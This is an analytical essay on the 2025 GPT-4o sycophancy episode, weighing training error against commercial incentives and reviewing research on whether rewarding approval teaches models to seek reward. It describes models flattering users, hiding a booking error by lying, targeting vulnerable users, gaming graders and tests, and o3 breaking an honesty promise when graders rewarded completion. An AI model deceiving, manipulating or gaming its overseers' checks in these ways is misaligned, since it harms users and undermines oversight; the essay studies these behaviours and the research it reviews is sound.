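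The hedging story supports Lambert's broader view that developers will always have to balance human preferences. They train out one fault and produce another, and he expects that RLHF "will never fully be solved". The task is hard partly because one default personality has to serve everybody. Some users told Jang's team that they liked the outgoing, emoji-filled GPT-4o for brainstorming, while others cringed at it. Jang wrote that a default everyone would find palatable was "not feasible but we need to get somewhere", in an answer quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*. She preferred to offer ready-made personalities instead of "30 sliders on traits". She also wanted to measure sycophancy in a more "'objective' and scalable way", according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025).

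Presets make sense for disagreements about emojis, but not for a model that congratulates people on stopping their medication, because whether that is safe doesn't depend on which personality the user likes. Jang partly recognised this, saying future models would need to distinguish affirming support from uncritical agreement.

Jang's claim that OpenAI didn't intend the flattery is plausible, though she had an obvious interest in making it. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, and it withdrew the update despite some embarrassment. Mikhail Parakhin's story of deliberate flattery was about Bing. But Jang denied only that the result was intended, and OpenAI did deliberately reward answers that users liked. VentureBeat's report of the session also doesn't mention the testers' unease, which OpenAI disclosed in its post of 2 May.

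The absence of malice also gives only limited support to the view that the sycophancy was an ordinary engineering error. People who fear approval-seeking AI can accept that everyone at OpenAI meant well, because their worry is about what training does to a model.

Lambert's confidence in OpenAI's motives came partly from talking to people who train models' behaviour at several labs. He reported that keeping users coming back wasn't "remotely on their radar" and that they cared more about getting models to handle sensitive subjects without refusing too much. That is useful evidence about the trainers, but they may not have had the final say over which version OpenAI released. In the ChinaTalk interview Lambert was less certain and said it was worth examining whether the flattery had been "somewhat intentional". He didn't know who at OpenAI chose between versions of a model, or by what criteria.

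## The case that commercial incentives produced it

Lambert blamed a training and testing error, but other commentators thought commercial motives explained the episode better. In their view, OpenAI was optimising for approval more than the model was. It wanted people to like ChatGPT and keep coming back, so it trained and selected a model that had that effect.

Stokel-Walker made this case most bluntly in the Guardian: "What happened this week wasn't really a bug. It was a feature." He argued that technology companies build AI systems to "maximise retention, engagement and emotional buy-in". His main evidence was the leaked instruction to match the user's vibe, which he read as a way to keep people engaged. This evidence is weak because OpenAI had used the phrase long before the April update and it doesn't mention engagement.

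Goedecke makes a more careful version of the case in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*. A dark pattern is a design that tricks people into doing something they would rather not do, such as a subscription that is easy to start but takes a phone call to cancel. Goedecke thought constant praise worked the same way, because it gets people to spend more time talking to the model. He also described how this could become a cycle, in which someone whom ChatGPT has convinced of their genius publishes a blog post, gets ignored or criticised, and goes back to ChatGPT for comfort.

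Some readers objected that flattery couldn't be a dark pattern because it emerged from training by accident. Goedecke replied that if a website's "unsubscribe" button breaks, customers don't care whether anyone broke it deliberately. He also thought AI companies produced flattery largely on purpose, to do well on benchmarks and retain users. His first reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A company that earns money from a broken button has little reason to look for the fault, even if it repairs the button promptly once people complain.

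Mowshowitz linked the commercial motive to the fear of approval-seeking AI. He accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement" and thought this would lead to "increasingly misaligned models", as quoted in Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025).

### What OpenAI measured

Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some of his colleagues didn't see why that mattered, because OpenAI had until then cared about whether its demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure, and HH did well on it.

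The Wall Street Journal later reported a closer connection between popularity and training. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described how ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, it did far better than expected.

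One person who had worked on the model told the reporters that the effect on daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

This is the best evidence for the commercial reading, because it suggests that people inside OpenAI knew about the benefit and the risk. It also helps explain why GPT-4o already flattered people before OpenAI added the thumbs ratings. But the sources were anonymous, and the "wow" remark was about training on user signals in general, not about HH. Users may also have had good reasons to prefer those early versions. For example, writing clearer emails makes a model more useful but doesn't raise its score on a science test.

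### The Code Orange memo

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering default model, and many users complained that it was cold. Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who learned of the message from four employees, reported that it linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

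Schechner and colleagues reported that OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange that spring over the opposite problem, sycophancy, and put more resources into understanding it. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reported that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and concluded that growth was increasingly "winning arguments" at the company. The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor.

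The Code Orange came six months after the April update, so we can't infer from it why OpenAI released HH. A company could also gain 5% more daily users without flattery, for instance by making its chatbot faster. But the message shows that executives thought the safer model was doing poorly with users and treated weak growth as urgent.

Altman's "code red" memo in December is stronger evidence, because he also named a method. He told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and said it should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues wrote that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of using such data and could now get the benefits. A spokeswoman told them that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT could be warmer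 "without it becoming overly agreeable".

OpenAI was under pressure to grow. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that ChatGPT had missed the company's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers.

### Whether engagement was a target

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The same day, it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. But in the same post, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

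In January 2026 OpenAI went further and promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The company could keep that promise while still trying to raise the number of people who return every day, which is a different measure.

Return visits are a reasonable measure of usefulness, since people go back to tools that work, but OpenAI would need other data to tell different kinds of daily users apart. A daily user could be someone who opens ChatGPT every morning to translate an email, or someone who talks to it for five hours every night because no one else agrees with them.

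The best evidence against the commercial reading is Lambert's report that the people who train models' behaviour weren't thinking about retention. He also thought OpenAI's culture favoured useful output over "engagement farming", even if this limited its earnings. But retention can influence a model even if its trainers don't think about it, because they can produce several versions and someone else can choose the one that brings people back.

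An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose trainers make five versions of a model that differ by chance in how much they flatter, and managers release the one with the highest return rate. The highest of five random values is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely the versions typically vary). If the correlation between return rate and flattery is 0.5, the chosen version will on average be more flattering than the mean by

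0.5 × 1.16 ≈ 0.58 standard deviations

One choice like this makes little difference, but the effect adds up if the trainers start each new batch from the last winner and the versions always vary by the same amount. After five rounds, the model would be 2.9 standard deviations more flattering than the original average, and more flattering than over 99% of the versions the trainers might have made at the start, even though nobody in the example rewarded or even measured flattery.

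The correlation between flattery and user satisfaction in OpenAI's own data is unknown. It might have been close to zero by April 2025, since extra flattery did little to raise satisfaction in Naveed and Fain's experiment. If so, selecting for satisfaction would have added very little flattery.

The dispute is partly about what "optimising for engagement" means. OpenAI probably chose the HH version partly because of its user return rates. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used those rates as a reward signal in training, or that anyone there wanted the model to flatter people.

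### When heavy use pays

Lambert pointed out, against the commercial explanation, that heavy users paying a flat fee are expensive for OpenAI because every answer uses computing power. But he added that wide use is ChatGPT's biggest advantage and that OpenAI has to protect it. He counted companion apps such as Character AI among its major competitors, in the way that TikTok competes with Netflix for people's time.

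Whether flattery is profitable depends on how the company makes money. Suppose each message costs one cent to answer, and a more flattering model makes people send 50% more messages. A subscriber who pays $20 a month now sends 450 messages a month instead of 300. The chance that they cancel in any month also falls from 10% to 8%, so the average subscription lasts 12.5 months instead of 10. A free user goes from 100 messages a month to 150, and ads, if there are any, earn 1.5 cents a message.

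| Profit (all numbers invented) | Ordinary model | More flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber, over the whole subscription | $170 | $194 |
| Free user without ads, per month | −$1.00 | −$1.50 |
| Free user with ads, per month | $0.50 | $0.75 |

The subscriber costs more each month but is worth more overall. Without ads, a free user who talks more loses the company more money, unless they later subscribe or help persuade investors that ChatGPT is growing. With ads, the extra conversation brings in enough revenue to cover its cost.

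ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, so advertising revenue can't explain the release of HH. Altman had called ads a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. OpenAI introduced them in February 2026 on its free and cheapest plans. By the end of August they were bringing in $1 billion a year on an annualized basis, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

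ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, though this might be a holiday peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so ads are still a small part of the business, but they have grown quickly.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for ads, including the promise about time spent and a promise that ads will not influence answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs the system that selects ads separately from the one that writes replies. That makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a reply, but OpenAI still has a reason to want more conversations, because each one is another place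 to show an ad.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned over the ads that February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she didn't object to advertising as such but had "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy". *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* quotes her New York Times essay, in which she noted reports that OpenAI was already trying to get more people to open ChatGPT every day, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". Her judgment carries some weight because she had worked there, but she based this claim on press reports and said only "likely".

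OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o that same month even though some users were deeply attached to the model and protested, but a company that cared only about money might have done the same. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which it estimated was about 100,000 people. Losing all of them would hardly have affected OpenAI's figures, and people who talk to a chatbot for hours are expensive to serve.

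OpenAI planned both a new consumer feature and a shift away from the consumer market. Platformer reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said in December 2025 that an "adult mode" for erotic conversation would arrive early the next year. But Calcalist's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* described a plan to focus on coding tools and business customers at the expense of consumers. Businesses that pay for working code have much less use for a model that praises bad code.

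### How incentives fit with the other explanations

Commercial incentives can explain why OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings and why it gave its A/B test results more weight than its testers' unease, but they can't explain what GPT-4o learned. The same pressure could produce a model that praises everyone by default or one that works out what each person will approve of, and both could raise the same metrics the company tracks.

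Flattery also does not require a commercial motive. A university lab that trained a chatbot on volunteers' ratings could get a flattering model for the reasons Shapira and colleagues give, even if it never planned to charge anyone.

The commercial explanation is also compatible with the update being an honest mistake. A company that selects for popularity tends to catch mistakes that hurt its business and release those that help it, even if its engineers make both kinds equally often.

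OpenAI's choice of replacement shows that it had other motives besides engagement. It knew that GG, the version it restored, was also too flattering. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Keeping those improvements was also a commercial choice, because people pay for a capable product.

If the April update was only a technical mistake, OpenAI should have become more careful with user signals and stayed careful when growth slowed. If commercial pressure was the deeper cause, the company would be tempted to rely on those signals again when growth slowed. Altman's December memo fits the second expectation, although OpenAI says it has changed its training so that user feedback can't become too powerful.

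### Changing the business or the training

If the April update was a training error, OpenAI's engineers can fix most of it. They can give user ratings less weight, use independent raters and run a sycophancy test before each release. Someone who blames commercial incentives can support these fixes and still doubt that they will last, because the executives who want more daily users can also decide how much flattery is acceptable.

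Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward and use them only to assess a finished model. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* he complained that the company had made no such commitment. His proposal would remove the most direct pressure towards flattery. But flattery can still build up from one update to the next if OpenAI releases whichever version gets the best ratings, as in the example with five versions. The company would also have to change how it chooses between models.

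OpenAI could measure something better than whether users come back. It says it is working on measures of long-term usefulness, which might include asking people weeks later whether ChatGPT's advice turned out well. Such measures would help only if OpenAI were willing to hold back a version that scored poorly on them, even if that version brought in more daily users.

Critics who don't trust the company to do this want outside rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented Archive of Human Candor Is Dangerous* points out that OpenAI's promise about time spent isn't binding. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* suggests that regulators could require independent audits of AI advertising systems, ban paid influence over answers, and make companies separate the teams that optimise ads from those that work on alignment.

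These rules target advertising, and none would have stopped HH, which OpenAI released when ChatGPT had no ads. An auditor would have needed to see how OpenAI weighed return rates against its testers' objections. A rule against choosing models by return rate would have covered HH, but it would also discourage real improvements, since people return more often to a better chatbot. A company that obeyed the rule would still have to train its model on somebody's judgment of what a good answer is.

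## Whether rewarding approval teaches a general aim

Training a model on judgments of its answers, whoever makes them, could teach it either just a habit of flattery or a general aim of winning approval. Mowshowitz feared the general aim. If the April update was an ordinary error, it probably taught GPT-4o to flatter people in chat and little else.

These views lead to different predictions:

| Test | A narrow habit of flattery | A general aim of winning approval |
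|---|---|---|
| A user asks for blunt criticism and rewards it | The model keeps praising | The model becomes blunt |
| A program scores the work instead of a person | The habit makes no difference | The model looks for whatever raises the score |
| The user can't see a mistake | The habit makes no difference | The model hides the mistake |
| The grader starts rewarding something else | The model changes only after more training | The model changes once it learns of the new preference |

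Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on the April update, because the company never released its weights. None of the experiments below included the update.

Habits can spread to new settings too. A model that has learned to praise business plans may also praise poems because the requests are similar, so flattery in a new setting is weak evidence that the model aims for approval. The evidence is much stronger if the model's behaviour changes when the grader's preferences change.

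### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on the kind of rating that OpenAI later blamed for the sycophancy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model on them using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

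The researchers used about 128,000 starting prompts in four settings. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, and others were undecided and wanted advice. Others asked political questions or wanted help booking a ticket. Llama had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds it was encouraging the users who wanted encouragement and playing down the risks when users were undecided. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political views.

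The model's behavior in the booking conversations was worse than flattery. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to hide the error (the hidden mistake in the table) by claiming that the booking had gone through or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea anyway. But the model had earned rewards for hiding errors in this setting, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only to flatter would start to lie about bookings.

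In another version of the experiment, most users gave sensible ratings and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those few from descriptions of their character, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An invented example shows why training can favour this. Suppose the vulnerable 2% give harmful encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for everybody earns an average of

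0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.96

If the model encourages only the vulnerable users, the average rises to 1. Training can pick up that small gain over many rounds, but a developer watching the average would hardly notice it.

The model also has to distinguish vulnerable users from others. With these ratings, encouragement increases the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. Since other users outnumber vulnerable ones by 49 to 1, the model needs a cue that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among other users. In the experiment, the researchers had a language model write user descriptions that implied gullibility or over-dependence on the chatbot. Real users rarely describe themselves so clearly, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has more evidence about them.

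A single habit can't explain why the model treated the two groups differently. But the model was trained on both groups, so it could have learned two habits and a cue for switching between them. To find out whether it aimed at approval, the researchers would have needed a group of users who rewarded a behavior it had never tried.

Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the trained models. The models often scored only slightly worse than before training, and sometimes better. A model that manipulated some users could therefore pass these tests, which makes them unsafe to rely on. The scores are also evidence that the training had a narrow effect, because a model that had become eager to please everybody should have scored as more sycophantic.

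The trained models' reasoning was ambiguous too. When the researchers gave them a private scratchpad, some of what the models wrote was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but they also gave reasons why the rewarded reply was the right one. That looks more like justifying a habit than planning to fool anyone, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its answer.

Adding ordinary safety data during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind, much as the checker did in the earlier invented example.

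All of these users were simulated. The researchers admitted that the ratings in one setting were unrealistic, but argued that they only had to be plausible for a small minority of people. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used feedback from real people, and the model's pointless goodbyes looked much more like a habit than an aim.

### From small faults to larger ones

If approval can become a general aim, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour should sometimes lead to others. Carson Denison and colleagues investigated this in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a study of reward tampering, where a model interferes with the process that scores it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a related question in 2025, starting from models that cheat on their training tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues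 cite both studies for the possibility that a model seeking reward might eventually try to take control of the scoring.

They also cite the Anthropic study as evidence that training a model on overt reward hacking makes it behave worse on prompts unlike those in its training. They attribute this to models learning to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task properly. But a model could also behave worse in general without seeking approval, for instance if training on one kind of rule-breaking made every kind more likely.

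A partial remedy called inoculation prompting gives some reason to take that alternative seriously. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the test is acceptable. They still reward it for the same cheating, but the cheating now follows their instructions. This reduces the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour, though it can still leave side effects. The damage therefore seems to depend partly on whether developers reward the model for going against their instructions.

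The user ratings in OpenAI's April training apparently contradicted its written rules, so some spread to other behaviour is plausible. But praising a poor idea is a much smaller violation than cheating on a test, and a model might not represent it as a violation at all.

### Changing what the grader wants

Højmark and Scheurer work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other misaligned behaviour, and their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a program or another model. A "belief" here means stored information that affects what the model does.

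To measure reward-seeking, the researchers had to change what a model believed about its grader. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred.

The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, blog posts and news articles, set in a world where graders had particular tastes. They began with harmless coding style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks.

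The first version of the test failed. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model that follows a grader's taste might similarly be assuming that users share that taste.

The researchers therefore put the authorities in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then compared how often each copy used double quotes:

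gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In the most worrying test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. This is how often the model broke its promise:

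| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Documents about a grader that rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the later copy and by 2 in the earlier one. A model with a commitment to honesty, or with a fixed habit of completing tasks at any cost, would have behaved the same way under both sets of documents.

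The later copy had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents, so that figure doesn't mean the documents made an honest model dishonest. Documents about a grader that favored honesty lowered the rate. The earlier copy became more honest with both sets of documents, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty.

The style tests gave similar results. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 followed the grader's preference more as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The results changed much less when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

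Højmark and colleagues report that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, has different internal patterns for training tasks that are easy to cheat on than for ones that are hard to cheat on. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which suggests that the representation was affecting its behaviour during training.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader. It fits the last row of the table well, at least for coding. But the o3 copies had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used in ChatGPT. The researchers also couldn't rule out some accidental difference between the sets of documents, though reversing the preferences makes that less of a worry.

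The main difficulty in applying Højmark and colleagues' results to GPT-4o is that its flattery happened mostly in ordinary chat. They limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested, and they suggest that a model might reason about graders on coding tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. A rule of thumb such as "people like encouragement" would have been enough to produce GPT-4o's flattery.

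### How a trait can spread without an aim

Training can also spread a trait that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that is visible in a model's replies, the equation is

change in the trait's average = covariance(ω, s)

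Here s measures how much of the trait a reply has, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the chance of that reply. The covariance is positive if replies with the trait tend to become more likely. This is true whether the trait caused the higher reward or only appeared alongside whatever did.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's replies agree with the user. A training step that rewards only correct answers multiplies the chance of each agreeing reply by 1.15, because agreeing replies happen to be correct more often, and multiplies the chance of every other reply by 0.9. The covariance is

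0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.06

Agreement therefore rises from 40% to 46%, although nobody rewarded it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with an answer suggested by the user, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The suggestions were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. When suggestions are usually right, copying them is an easy way to earn the reward.

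To measure sycophancy, the team showed each trained model 512 problems with wrong suggestions. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user had suggested it with how often the model chose that same answer when the user had suggested a different wrong one. The equation closely matched the changes they measured during training.

The equation is true by definition for any change in the model, so the match shows only that researchers can estimate its terms accurately from a sample of replies. A developer can use the equation to detect that sycophancy is increasing along with a rewarded behaviour, but not to explain why the two go together.

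A model can become more sycophantic without being rewarded for pleasing people and without aiming at anything. GPT-4o's flattery could have increased in April alongside a trait OpenAI did want, such as warmth or helpfulness. OpenAI said that memory and fresher data were among the changes that may have contributed, and this is one way that changes unrelated to ratings could have had an effect.

### Why varied training might produce an aim

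If habits and aims can both earn rewards, developers need to know which one training will favour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as trying to find out what earns reward. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that enough variety can make reward-seeking prevail even when it starts out very rare.

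An invented example shows the reason. Suppose training includes N equally common kinds of task. A separate habit works for each kind, and training strengthens it only on those tasks. Seeking reward works slightly less well, but training strengthens it on every task. If seeking reward starts out a million times less likely than any one habit, and the total amount of training is fixed, the final odds might be

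odds of seeking reward = 10⁻⁶ × exp(16 − 20/N)

| Kinds of task (N) | Odds of seeking reward against the local habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 55 million |
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 7.3 to 1 |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. With one kind of task, the habit becomes much stronger than the general strategy, but with 100 kinds, each habit gets so little practice that the general strategy becomes stronger. The example leaves out that training slows once a habit earns nearly all the available reward, which would favor the habits.

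Whether rewarding approval teaches a general aim depends on how varied the rewarded behaviour is. ChatGPT's users ask about almost everything, but praise can win approval on nearly every topic. If calling both poems and business plans brilliant works, a model doesn't need a separate habit for each. In the April update, training GPT-4o on user ratings may therefore have favoured one simple habit.

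Training would push a model much harder towards a general aim if different graders rewarded conflicting things and the model could tell which grader it faced. These conditions are more common in modern training, because developers use many kinds of automatic tests along with judgments from people and other models. This is a reason to worry more about recent models than about GPT-4o.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models often cheat or play down problems to score well. It describes this behaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but says it looks increasingly like a general motivation to do well in training and tests. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* connects this motivation with Ajeya Cotra's Sycophants, but warns against assuming that a model must care about reward itself. Several similar aims are at least as plausible, and they carry different risks.

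### Training that stays narrow

Developers who try to improve a model's behaviour often find that the improvement doesn't carry over to other situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

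If training in good character stays narrow, training in flattery might stay narrow too, which supports the view that GPT-4o learned a chat habit. But this narrowness could also make the habit harder to fix, because training a model not to flatter people about their business plans might leave it flattering them about their medical decisions.

Rewarding good behaviour in some areas does sometimes improve it in others. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe an OpenAI study in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour on several other alignment tests. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open OpenAI model, after only 100 training steps. The trained model was also harder to push into a bad persona with prompts. They got much weaker results on two other models, and suggest that their training data may not have been good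 enough or that newer models may have had less room to improve.

The same kind of training can therefore have broad effects on one model and narrow effects on another. This makes it risky to infer what happened to GPT-4o from a single experiment, especially one on a much smaller model.

OpenAI's new system prompt quickly reduced the flattery, but this does not show that the fault was narrow. A model that had learned a general aim of winning approval would probably also have flattered less, since the prompt told it that flattery was unwelcome.

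Højmark and colleagues point out that training against flattery might likewise change what a model believes its grader rewards in a particular setting, but leave intact its general tendency to follow graders. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. To show that training had removed this tendency, a developer would have to test the model where it expects no reward for honesty.

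### How OpenAI could test the April update

On this evidence, GPT-4o's flattery was more likely a habit than an aim. It praised people who plainly disliked praise, and praise won approval on so many subjects that training did little to favor anything more sophisticated. The experiments with o3 make the larger danger much more credible, but they involved a different model, whose training strongly favored keeping track of a grader.

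The findings about vulnerable users leave open whether GPT-4o had also learned to treat certain users differently. If it had, those users' conversations would be the least likely to appear in screenshots. OpenAI would have to check its own records, for example by comparing HH's replies to similar requests from people with very different histories.

If OpenAI still has copies of HH and GG, it could also settle much of the question with a method its own researchers helped develop. It could make two copies of each model and train each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the people who rate ChatGPT reward blunt criticism and OpenAI's leadership wants praise. In the other, these preferences are reversed. OpenAI could then ask all four copies to assess the same weak business plans.

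If the updated model praised the plans about equally often after both sets of documents, that would point to a habit of praising. If its praise depended strongly on what raters wanted, and the earlier model's did not, the April training had probably pushed the model towards seeking approval. If both models' praise depended equally strongly on what raters wanted, the tendency was older than the update.

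Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. In some of the settings Højmark and colleagues tested, models rarely recalled the documents' content, so OpenAI would first have to check that HH had learned what its raters supposedly wanted.

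## What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI has not published an experiment like the one on HH. Its public response to the April update was mostly promises, made in posts on 29 April and 2 May 2025, about how it would train, test and announce later versions of ChatGPT. It has since documented several of the changes but has revealed very little about how it uses people's ratings in training.

### The version it restored

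OpenAI went back to GG, the version it had released in late March, and described it as having "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the versions Altman meant when he called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. OpenAI's own account supports them, because it wrote that it had returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version". GG was therefore the update just before HH, so the last two updates up to HH must include it.

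After the rollback to GG, GPT-4o remained the default for more than three months. OpenAI updated it during that time and may have made it less sycophantic, but users had no easy way to tell.

### What became of the promises

| Promise | Public evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Let bad behaviour block a release | OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 over deception and overstepping its instructions | Documented, though not for flattery |
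| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published sycophancy results for GPT-5 | Documented for at least one model |
| Improve A/B tests | OpenAI looked for harmful replies during a live trial in 2026 | Partly documented |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | OpenAI has described its methods but not how it weighs them | Unknown |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | No clear example | Unknown |
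| Explain updates and their limitations | OpenAI published test results for some updates, including scores that fell | Partly documented |
| Change how it uses feedback | OpenAI said it had done so but gave no details | Partly documented |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Users can choose settings such as "candid" and "friendly" | Documented |

The promise to let bad behaviour block a release addressed the decision that went wrong in April. OpenAI committed to stopping a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* took this to mean that excessive agreeableness would be enough to stop an update. But OpenAI promised only to "formally consider" such problems as blocking concerns,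 and didn't say how bad they would have to be.

A worse safety score doesn't necessarily stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model for everyday chat, lists how often the model's replies to deliberately difficult prompts stayed within OpenAI's rules. Compared with the previous model, the score fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, with a separate safeguard against graphic sexual content. This may well have been sensible, since a gory story is rarely dangerous, but someone at the company still decides which failures matter.

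OpenAI moved fairly quickly on sycophancy tests. On the Monday after the April release, the teams behind ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to work out what had gone wrong. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, their main conclusion was that they urgently needed such tests. By August, OpenAI was reporting a sycophancy test in the GPT-5 system card.

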